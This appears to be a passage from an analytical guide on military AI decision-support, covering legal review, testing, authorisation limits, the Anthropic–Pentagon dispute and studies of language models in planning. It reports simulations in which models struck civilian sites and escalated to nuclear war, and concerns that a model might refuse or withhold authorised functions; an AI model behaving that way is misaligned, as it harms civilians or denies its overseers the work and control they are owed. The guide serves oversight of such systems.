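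The same program can do both kinds of task, so the distinction applies to tasks and not to products. One way to apply it is to ask whether the commander could say beforehand what would make an answer wrong. This is easy for the strength of a bridge, but for "the most valuable target" it is possible only if the commander has already said what destroying the target is supposed to achieve.

The line between tasks that serve the commander's will and tasks that replace it is not sharp. Even a search for strong bridges depends on which survey the program uses, and a commander's aims change with what the screen shows. The distinction still helps in deciding which tasks need the closest attention, and a task that mostly replaces the commander's will should not be on the permitted list.

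### Does Article 36 cover decision support?

Article 36 requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, so buying a commercial product does not remove this duty. The drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and lawyers disagree about whether these terms cover software that only advises people.

Klonowska stresses in *Article 36*, a chapter in the 2020 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, that a decision-support system can play a critical part in hostilities without carrying out attacks itself. Assaad and Dorsey go further and treat such systems as weapon systems that states must review. The Cove's article points to Damian Copeland's work on AI as a method of warfare, which could be another ground for review. A program that changes how a force finds and chooses its targets could be a method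 even if nobody would call it a weapon.

The contrary view is that Article 36 concerns the things and tactics that do harm. Maps and binoculars also help people attack, and no one reviews them. A person stands between the software and the strike, and the rules on precautions already govern that person's decision. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) partly supports this view. It argues that reviews now cover systems that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects, but it excludes cyber espionage because espionage only collects information passively. By the same reasoning, a program that stores and displays reports would need no review. A program that picks vehicles out of those reports and proposes striking them is harder to call passive.

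The broader view is weak for a tool that drafts fuel tables but more convincing for software that proposes targets, matches weapons to them or estimates civilian deaths, since a mistake in any of these tasks can lead directly to an unlawful attack. States have not settled the question, so an officer can't assume that a system has been reviewed. The legal adviser should ask the ministry whether it reviewed the system and for which use. If it did not, the headquarters can request a review and meanwhile keep the tool out of decisions about attacks.

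A favourable review may establish very little. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Israel's Gospel and Lavender could in principle satisfy the formal criteria, because the problem lay more in how the military used them than in their design. Almost any advisory program has some lawful use, so a reviewer who checks only whether one exists will approve nearly everything. It is more useful to ask under what conditions this headquarters could lawfully use the program for the tasks on its list.

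### When a changed model needs a new review

The Cove's article says academics are still debating whether a decision-support system needs another review after its developer updates, retrains or replaces the model, and calls for Australia to publish a rule on when one is required. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough, partly because models can change and adapt in use.

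Some models stay fixed after delivery. Anthropic's Claude is one of them, according to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The supplier cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it completely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it for operations. A headquarters using such a model can at least know the date its old test results stopped applying.

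A fixed model can still become less reliable because its surroundings change. The enemy may start moving ammunition in bread vans, or the staff may connect a new sensor or lower the threshold for marking a vehicle. Any of these changes can matter as much as a new version of the model.

A full legal review of every security patch would leave headquarters running old software with known faults. Rerunning the same tests after each change is more practical, with results compared by category because an overall score can hide a new problem. Suppose the old model misidentified 100 of 1,000 test objects and the new one misidentifies 70. The new model makes fewer errors overall, but it misidentifies 30 of the 40 ambulances in the set, where the old one misidentified four. Lawyers should review the system again when a new kind of error like this appears, or when the system is given a new task or a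 new type of data. If a patch leaves every result the same, the legal adviser can note it without a full review.

### Testing under the expected conditions

Testers need recent images and reports from the area of operations, with answers that people have verified and the developer has not seen. The test set should include smoke, darkness, failed sensors and decoys, as well as civilians doing things that could look military, such as driving in convoy.

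Even a program that makes no mistakes in 100 tests could have a true error rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a headquarters that used it 5,000 times could expect about 150 errors.

The staff need testing along with the software. According to the court's order, the Pentagon's evaluators compare a model's behaviour with human responses to the same prompts, which shows how the model performs alone. Officers may do worse with a good model than without it if they stop checking its output, so testers should also plant errors in the output and count how many the staff catch.

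Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and add that simulations can't fully reproduce one. Testing is still worthwhile, but the report to the commander should list the untested conditions as prominently as the test scores, so that the commander can withhold permission to use the system under those conditions.

### Limits, training and the power to suspend

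Commanders can base the limits on the test results, allowing the system to work only in places and on types of target that resemble those in the tests. The permission should expire after a fixed time so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it. How old the data may be depends on how quickly the facts in question change.

The most useful training exercise for a commander is probably to receive a persuasive recommendation that is wrong. Staff officers need to practise doing the task by hand, or nobody will dare to switch the software off. Legal advisers should learn enough about the data to recognise an evasive answer about its origin.

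The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's model. The commander has never met the analysts behind it and, with no procedure for the situation, must invent one on the spot. The article calls for military colleges to start teaching the subject now because training changes even more slowly than doctrine.

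An officer with the power to suspend the system must be on duty at all times. That officer should not have to prove a fault first, because the next attack may begin before there is proof. If the system belongs to an ally, a commander may be able to refuse its output but not stop the ally from using it. Everyone in the headquarters needs to know this before the operation. Whoever suspends a system also has to consider the plans it has already influenced, such as a target list produced earlier that day, because switching the system off does not change them.

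### A one-page authorisation

A division headquarters might authorise a planning tool as follows. The division, the tool and the figures are invented.

| Entry | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Tool | Planning assistant, version 4.2, with the settings and data feeds in the annex |
| Where and when | East of the river, in daylight, for 14 days from signature |
| Permitted tasks | Summarise orders and reports with links to the originals; list the restrictions in them; forecast travel times and fuel; draft courses of action; mark possible military vehicles for an analyst to check |
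| Not permitted | Proposing people or buildings as targets; passing anything directly to a weapon |
| Judgements reserved to people | The aim and the acceptable risk; the criteria for comparing courses of action; the choice of plan; whether a target is lawful; whether civilian harm would be excessive |
| Maximum age of data | Vehicle images: 30 minutes. Road conditions: 12 hours |
| Known errors | Missed 6 of 120 restrictions (5%). Missed 60 of 400 military vehicles (15%). Of 425 vehicles marked as military, 85 were civilian (20%) |
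| Not tested | Darkness, heavy smoke, roads crowded with refugees |
| Permission ends if | Anyone changes the model, settings or data feeds; the division leaves the area; refugees start using the roads; more than 25% of a weekly sample of 200 marked vehicles are civilian |
| Responsible officer | Chief of plans (name and telephone number) |
| May suspend | Commander, deputy commander, chief of plans, legal adviser, senior watch officer. Only the commander may restore the tool, after hearing the legal adviser |
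| Without the tool | The staff works from the original reports and approves fewer targets |

An order may contain twenty restrictions. If the software misses 5% of restrictions and the misses are independent, the chance that its summary leaves out at least one is 64%. The software can therefore help officers navigate an order, but somebody still has to read the original.

The weekly sample also needs to be large enough to keep false alarms rare. If the staff checked only 40 marks a day, chance alone would push the civilian share above 25% about one day in six, even if the tool was performing as it had in the tests, and officers would soon learn to ignore the alarm. With a weekly sample of 200 marks, this would happen in only about 3% of weeks.

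The page permits the use of a tool but does not approve any attack. An officer who later defends a strike by saying that the commander authorised the software has misread the page.

### Can people exercise control in advance?

Supporters of advance control argue that people make better decisions before an operation than during it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* applies this argument to such weapons, describing human control as a series of judgements that designers, commanders and operators make over a system's life. Operators get tired, trust the machine too much and often can't keep up with it, so the limits a commander sets beforehand on area, duration and categories of target may have more effect than a last-minute intervention.

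Much of this also applies to planning. The commander in the example excluded buildings as targets in advance, which prevented mistakes that a tired watch officer might have let through at night. The commander could also first consult engineers and lawyers who would have been unavailable at that hour.

The objection to deciding in advance is that people cannot foresee everything that happens in war. Just Security's article concedes that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Suppose families in the division's area begin to flee in old army lorries. At first there are only a few, so nobody records refugees on the roads. The software marks one of the lorries as a target in daylight, east of the river, from an image ten minutes old. The software has stayed within every limit, but an attack would kill a family.

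An advance permission cannot legally cover this case, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after the commander has signed the permission. Someone who can recognise the family and stop the strike has to be watching. Just Security's own scheme keeps operators to observe the system and end an engagement that would break the law.

Control in advance therefore works well against dangers that someone foresaw, and leaves the rest to whoever is on duty. Relying on it alone would be even harder to justify for a planning tool than for an autonomous weapon, because the tool's recommendations always reach a person who can refuse them, while a weapon may be out of contact after launch.

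### When the supplier sets limits as well

Suppliers can use contracts to restrict how their software is used. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

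According to the district court's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei said the company's limits on Claude's use came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

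Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic the next day of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote that it wanted a role in approving those decisions. He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms. In April, MeriTalk quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belonged to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

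The Pentagon's objection to real-time calls is sound, because a commander can't wait for a company's answer during an attack and the company would know almost nothing about the target. Anthropic's warning about reliability is a separate matter. Commanders need such warnings whatever the contract permits, since even if it allows "all lawful uses", the software may be bad at some of those uses. If a supplier has found that its model does a task badly, the authorisation should list that among the known errors.

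A supplier also relies on the customer to observe its limits. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If a headquarters wants its officers to respect such limits, it has to copy them into its own authorisation and check that officers follow them.

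### Replacing a model during a war

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. On 5 March, while US forces were at war with Iran, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products.

An authorisation like the one above would end when the model changes. The safest approach is to keep the old model on its existing tasks while the new one works on the same problems, and to compare the two before anyone relies on the new one. The staff's experience with the old model doesn't automatically apply to its replacement. An officer who has learned that the old model overestimates enemy strength may keep discounting the figures even when the new model's are accurate. If the deadline arrives before the tests are finished,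 the work goes back to people, and the headquarters plans fewer attacks.

A new model may also refuse tasks that its predecessor performed. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. In September 2026, the appeals court in Washington gave weight to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design the model to withhold functions the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is compatible with Lin's finding about delivered models, because a supplier that cannot reach a model already in use can still shape the next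 one. Testers should therefore check a replacement for refusals and incomplete answers as well as mistakes.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded the procurement law it relied on. But on 25 September, the Washington court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but thought the designation depended on what Anthropic does, not on its motives. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

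Neither court questioned the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. Anthropic's own lawyer had argued that the government could simply decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. Unless a later ruling changes this, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. American headquarters that relied on Claude have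 to test its replacement as a new system.

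## Keeping the choices in the plan with the commander

A headquarters can test a new model thoroughly, limit it to planning tasks and still find that the software has in effect chosen the plan. The invented authorisation let the tool draft courses of action, but every draft depends on choices about where civilians are, which responses are worth considering and how the enemy will react. These choices affect whether the planned attacks are lawful. To keep control of these choices, the commander has to decide some things before the output arrives, and someone on the staff has to make a specific check afterwards.

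| Planning step | Legal judgement the output may contain | What the commander settles first | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Civilians have left the area | Which facts about civilians the plan depends on | Compare the summary with a list the staff wrote without it |
| Developing courses of action | No feasible option would harm fewer civilians | Which kinds of option must appear | Ask what the software discarded, and why |
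| Wargaming | The attack will bring the expected advantage | At least two ways the enemy might react | Run the plan again with a person playing the enemy |
| Comparison | A given military gain is worth a given number of deaths | The criteria, and the least effect the mission needs | Find the weights at which the ranking changes |
| Orders | The attack stays lawful without a condition the draft leaves out | The conditions on which approval depends | Someone who did not draft the orders looks for each condition |

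### Assumptions about civilians

During mission analysis, a model might summarize a file on a town as "population largely evacuated", when the original report records only that the mayor ten days ago told people to leave. If the staff takes the summary as fact, every later estimate of civilian deaths will start too low. The staff may also mistake a man in the street for a fighter because the civilians have supposedly gone, although the law requires them to presume he is a civilian when his status is in doubt.

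*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this planning step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good analysis. Another model graded the analyses. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that had to be pieced together from several, and 33% for judgements that no document stated.

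About 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were statements graders could identify as wrong. An officer who checks every sentence of such a summary against its source will therefore miss most of its faults. The models also made errors of certainty, such as treating an unconfirmed report as established. In the part of the analysis that lists known facts, they made the mistake the graders were looking for in 44% of cases.

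Three of the four authors work at Scale AI. The company is building Thunderforge, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate how badly models plan, though a hard test can also help sell a specialised product. The bigger weakness is that no human staff took the test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that writing one such brief takes a planning team a week or more. Officers might leave out just as much, so the results show what kind of fault to look for, but not that a staff would do better alone.

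Before anyone opens the summary, the staff should write down the questions about civilians that the plan depends on, such as how many people remain, where they shelter, which hospital, bakery or pumping station they rely on, and who is likely to return if the front moves. The staff can then mark each answer in the summary as confirmed, assumed or missing, with a date. They should not leave the list of questions to the model, because working out what a commander still needs to know before deciding was the task the models did worst, with a pass rate of 31%.

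### Options that never reach the commander

The duty to take precautions includes looking for a less harmful way to achieve the aim. A list of only three strikes suggests that no less harmful option could be found, even if the software did not search for one.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, describes an experiment the service held in Las Vegas in May 2026. One group of tools recommended actions against a target, another ranked the aircraft or other capabilities that could carry them out, and a third built courses of action around the best matches. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said he wanted computers to help present the "highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. Some of the actions may be non-lethal, but every option starts from a target and something to do to it, so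 someone outside the workflow has to ask whether to leave the target alone.

Including a restrained option may not be enough either. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that involved some concession. The most accommodating option any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A model acting as an adviser may behave differently from one playing a national leader, but a staff that asks only for the "best" options could easily receive a list with no restrained ones.

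The commander can prevent this by naming the kinds of option that must appear, such as one that keeps explosive weapons out of the town, one that waits, and one that attacks nothing. The software may draft them. The staff then has to make sure each is a serious plan, because the waiting option could easily be given too few troops to succeed. The staff should also see which plans the software discarded. A filter that drops every plan lasting more than six hours might remove a plan to strike after the market closes, though nobody meant to rule that out.

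### What the Air Force trials measured

The most concrete published figures on AI-generated courses of action come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments. The Air Force reported the results itself, and software teams had two weeks to build their tools in the second experiment, DASH 2.

In that experiment, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. In its press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the U.S. Air Force rated the tools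 as about as accurate as people and said that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive results. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools were up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard. If that gap holds up, it is a strong reason to use such tools, because a commander gains nothing from a human plan that doesn't work.

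However, the comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which the organisers introduced by hand through events such as airfield closures. The 97% therefore does not show that developers have fixed the kind of error that General Claude described. A "tactically valid" plan is also not necessarily lawful, because a plan with enough fuel, the right aircraft and a workable route can still target a building full of civilians.

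Later trials have added little to these numbers. After the May 2026 experiment, one captain estimated that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken before. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and described only initial trends in speed.

The number of plans creates a further problem. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for a single problem. Some other program or rule has to reduce the 300 to a handful, and that reduction may matter more than the commander's choice among the remaining few.

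### What language models did when they could choose targets

The Air Force accounts do not report whether the plans would have been lawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) came closer to testing this, using 90 simulated air conflicts. In each, one language model controlled six countries for 14 turns and could take three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

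| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

The intervals are wide, and only the difference between the LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 averages was statistically clear. All three models chose many more strikes on dual-use sites, about 15 to 17 per simulation. Such strikes can be lawful if the site is a military objective and the attack follows the other rules.

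The civilian strikes look rarer as a share of all decisions. Six countries each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and a program choosing at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 struck them less than a tenth as often. The models mostly avoided these targets, but a staff could not rely on them to do so. The list also named the targets plainly, whereas in a real war much of the difficulty is recognising that a cluster of tents is a refugee camp.

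Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike in the simulations an expected death toll based on past attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A staff that repeatedly asks a model to revise a plan should therefore check later versions as carefully as the first.

Simulations like this can show that a tendency exists and that two models differ under the same conditions, but not how often a headquarters would receive an unlawful proposal, let alone how often a commander would accept it. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group, and newer models have replaced the three it tested. Strikes on military targets had no casualty figure, so the simulations could not detect a disproportionate attack on a lawful target. A headquarters would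 learn more by running its own model and officers through the same scenarios.

### The opponent in the wargame

The military advantage and civilian harm a commander expects from an attack both depend on what the enemy does next. Destroying a bridge may stop an enemy brigade. If the brigade instead turns towards a second bridge beside a hospital, the attack has gained little and moved the fighting closer to the patients. A wargame that assumes the brigade will stop may therefore overstate the advantage that the commander weighs against the expected harm to civilians when judging proportionality.

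Payne's simulated crises show how unreliable an imagined opponent can be. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Without a deadline, it typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing; with one, it typically went beyond threatening strategic nuclear attack. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional mobilisation, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

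These are small numbers, and Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a staff that tests a plan against a model with no time limit could easily get a different result if it added a deadline. Payne also describes an earlier experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, that did include people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and their behaviour did not vary meaningfully with the opponent's character.

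Before the wargame, intelligence officers should write down the enemy reaction they consider most likely and the one they fear most, with reasons. They should do the same for civilians, who may flee along a road the plan relies on. If none of these reactions occurs in the wargame, it has not tested the plan against the staff's own expectations. Afterwards, an officer who knows the enemy can play the opponent for the two or three moves that decide the result. This takes much less time than replaying the whole game and shows whether the leading plan is still ahead when the opponent does something hard to counter.

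### Who chose the weights?

Suppose a staff compares three plans to cut off supplies to an enemy brigade. Plan A bombs a depot in a town by day, plan B bombs it at night, and plan C blocks the road outside the town. The software gives each plan a mission effect out of 100, forecasts civilian deaths, and calculates:

Score = mission effect − w × expected civilian deaths

The weight, w, is the number of points of mission effect that the formula will give up to avoid one expected death.

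| Plan | Mission effect | Expected civilian deaths | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | **84** | 66 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 3 | 78.5 | **74** | 65 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

The forecasts are the same in all three columns, but each column has a different winner, so whoever set w made the choice. That person might have been a developer who entered 0.5 because the demonstration needed some value to run. A value of 0.5 treats one point of mission effect as worth two lives.

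The staff can report which plan comes first over each range of w, so the commander does not have to pick a value: A below about 1.1, B between 1.1 and 3.3, and C above that. The commander can then choose between B and C by asking whether ten more points of effect are worth three expected deaths. To answer that, the commander has to know what ten points mean on the ground, such as one more day before the brigade can attack.

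Defenders of the formula can reply that every choice implies a weight. A commander who prefers B to C has accepted three expected deaths for ten points, and writing the weight down at least makes decisions consistent and open to criticism. This is a good reason to work out the implied weight after a decision, but a poor reason to fix it beforehand, because the value of a military gain changes with the situation. The formula also gives the twelfth death the same weight as the first, and it leaves out injuries and destroyed homes.

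Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* records a panel at the first REAIM summit in 2023, where the Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen suggested another way to present the results. A system could set out the advantages and disadvantages of several options, instead of only the one with the highest score, and leave the value trade-offs to people.

Before seeing any scores, the commander should decide the criteria, keep civilian harm in its own column, and state the minimum effect the mission needs. If an effect of 70 is enough to cut off the brigade, plan A's extra 20 points may be worth nothing. Once the scores are in, the staff should test the forecasts as well as the weights. With w at 2, plan B scores higher only if it is expected to kill fewer than five people. If the forecast is three deaths but the true number could easily be six, there is no clear winner.

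### A top rank does not make a plan lawful

A ranking compares plans with each other, so one of them comes first even if all are unlawful. The formula also lets enough mission effect offset any violation, which the law does not allow at any weight. At a weight of 0.5, a fourth plan that scored 100 for effect by shelling a functioning hospital and killing ten patients would get 95 points and rank above the other three.

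Plan A could be unlawful even if twelve deaths would not be excessive, because the night attack in plan B may be a feasible way to destroy the same depot with less harm. Plan C could be unlawful even with no expected deaths. If it also shut down the pumping station that supplies the town's drinking water, it might breach the separate rule protecting things that civilians need to survive, and a score that counts only deaths would not reflect that.

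The proportionality rule applies to attacks, and a plan usually contains several. All three deaths in plan B might come from one strike on a minor radio mast, where they could be excessive, while the strike on the depot harms nobody. Britain and some other states assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", so a commander may consider linked strikes together. That reading is hard to apply to an entire campaign plan, and the total on a comparison chart cannot replace an assessment of each attack.

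Lawyers should therefore assess each plan before anyone ranks it, and the staff should change or drop any plan that fails. People become attached to the plan that ranks first, and a legal objection is much harder to accept once units have started moving fuel. Early assessment also saves the staff from wargaming a plan it can't use. No lawyer can assess 300 drafts, but the staff can use simple rules to remove those that strike protected sites, and the lawyer can examine the few that remain.

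The result is provisional because the facts will change before the attack. A useful legal opinion on plan B would say that the strike appears lawful if the depot still holds ammunition and the night shift has gone home. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the REAIM panel that an algorithm's output can only be a technical proxy that supports a legal judgement. For example, a program could count cars outside the depot to check whether the night shift has gone home, but it would miss workers who came by bus.

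### Conditions that disappear from the orders

Suppose the commander approves plan B on condition that the aircraft strike after ten at night, that ammunition lorries are still using the depot, and that the crew breaks off the attack if people appear in the yard. A model then turns the plan into the order "destroy the depot by midnight". The order is clear and consistent with the plan, but it permits an attack at nine, while people are still at work.

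In the MA-Bench tests, language models did better at finding limits than at any other part of mission analysis, but still missed more than a quarter of the points. Orders pass through several headquarters, each of which rewrites them for its own units. Even at the 5% miss rate of the invented planning tool, an order with ten conditions would have only about a one in five chance of keeping them all through three independent rewritings.

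The commander should write and number the conditions before the software drafts the orders. An officer who did not prepare the draft can then check that each numbered condition appears in the version that reaches the unit, and the unit's commander can repeat the conditions back. These checks take minutes and catch omissions that someone reading only the finished order would probably miss.

Conditions may also change after orders have gone out. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, writes that the rules of engagement changed during a recent DASH scenario, but gives no figures for how well the tools or the crews adapted. When a rule changes during an operation, the staff has to find every draft and order that relied on the old one, because updating the text in the software's library does not correct orders already sent to pilots.

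### Comparing ways to keep the choice human

A staff can draft its own plan before looking at the AI's. This plan does not start from the machine's output, so it offers some protection against automation bias and gives the commander something to compare with the AI's plans. It also helps the staff catch omissions, which were the models' most common failure in mission analysis. One page with the aim, two options and the main danger to civilians is enough to reveal any large difference from the AI's plans. The staff can write it while the software runs, and open the AI's plans only when the page is finished.

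The protection is incomplete because officers who have worked with a tool for months may start to plan as it does, and they may be using the same faulty map. The human draft may also not be the better one. By the Air Force's figures, fewer than half of the human options in DASH 3 were viable. The draft is meant to show where the plans differ and make the staff find out why.

Requiring alternatives takes less time. Software can produce another option in seconds, so staff spend most of the time examining it. The requirement works best when the commander already knows what kind of option the software tends to leave out. It can't help staff find a possibility that nobody thought to require, and a busy staff may treat it as a form to complete.

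A dissenting reviewer is an officer who has to make the best case against the leading plan. The reviewer needs access to the original reports, because someone who sees only the finished plan can criticise little more than its logic. The reviewer's promotion should not depend on the officer who wrote the plan. A thorough review could take hours, which is reasonable before a major operation but too long when responding to an ambush.

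For this job, a person who has served in the area, or talked to the people living there, is more likely than another language model to bring something new. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that the proportions of different kinds of failure hardly varied between models, so a second model may also fail mainly by leaving things out. Thunderforge's design already includes several AI agents that criticise a plan, and they may well catch an arithmetic error or an impossible flight time.

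A lawyer who joins at mission analysis can point out a dam or a hospital before the staff have put much work into the plan, while they can still plan around it. At the REAIM panel, Klaudia Klonowska argued similarly that software designers should consider the law from the beginning. Joining early takes more of the lawyer's time, which is already scarce. A lawyer who has helped to shape a plan may also be slower to find fault with it, so a different lawyer should review the most dangerous attacks if one is available.

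The Air Force's accounts do not compare these methods, so any ranking depends more on reasoning than on measurement. For a plan prepared over days, the staff's own first draft is probably the best single safeguard because it is the only one of the four that starts with independent work. When the staff has less than an hour, required alternatives and a lawyer who already knows the operation are more realistic.

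### What the extra time costs

Armed forces are adopting these tools largely for speed, and the safeguards sacrifice some of that speed. If the staff in DASH 2 had finished its own plans before opening the software's plans, the commander would have waited 16 minutes instead of eight seconds. The software would still have added options, but it would not have sped up the decision.

The wait hardly matters for a fixed site such as the depot, but if a battery is shelling a town, people may die while the staff completes its draft. A rule that always required a separate human plan would therefore be bad. It is better to do the human planning earlier. A staff that expects shelling can prepare several responses the day before, have a lawyer assess them, and set the conditions for each. Software can then help match a prepared response to the battery's position, but the people on duty still have to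 check that the conditions hold.

Davison asked the REAIM panel whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit. The law requires people to make certain judgements, so an operation is too fast if they can't make them in time, though no treaty gives a limit in minutes.

The headquarters can also choose how to use the time it saves. The captain in the May 2026 experiment said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each. A commander could ask for three an hour. The team would still produce about three times as much as before, and it would have twenty minutes per plan to find out what had been left out.

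## Checking a recommendation when time is short

Extra time helps only if the officer can use it to find information the program has not already used. An officer who spends twenty minutes rereading the program's summary has mostly checked its wording. During an attack the officer may have two minutes or less, so the headquarters has to decide beforehand what counts as a check and what to do when there is no time for one.

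### What a real check needs

The officer needs information that did not come from the program. If a model has marked a building in drone footage, looking at the same footage with the model's red box around the building adds little. A call to the patrol that walked past that morning might add a lot. Sources that look separate can share an origin, such as when an analyst's report and the model's label both rely on one intercepted phone call.

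There must be enough time to get that information, think about it and still stop the attack. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a general study of what being in control means, divides control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists too little reaction time among the ways it fails. An officer who notices a mistake after the missile has been launched has sensed the problem and decided what to do, but too late to intervene.

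Competence here means being able to recognise a command post or an ammunition lorry without the program's help and knowing which mistakes the program tends to make. Officers who have only worked with marked images may not be able to recognise these things unaided.

Officers may be told they can refuse a recommendation, but most will learn to approve if they have to explain every refusal to a superior and never an approval. Commanders can detect this by comparing an officer's approvals with the system's error rate in tests. If tests showed that 5% of recommendations were wrong and an officer has approved 500 in a row, about 25 of those were probably wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint an officer to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Those reports should also include mistaken refusals, which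 should not count against the officer who made them.

### Do officers follow wrong advice?

Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

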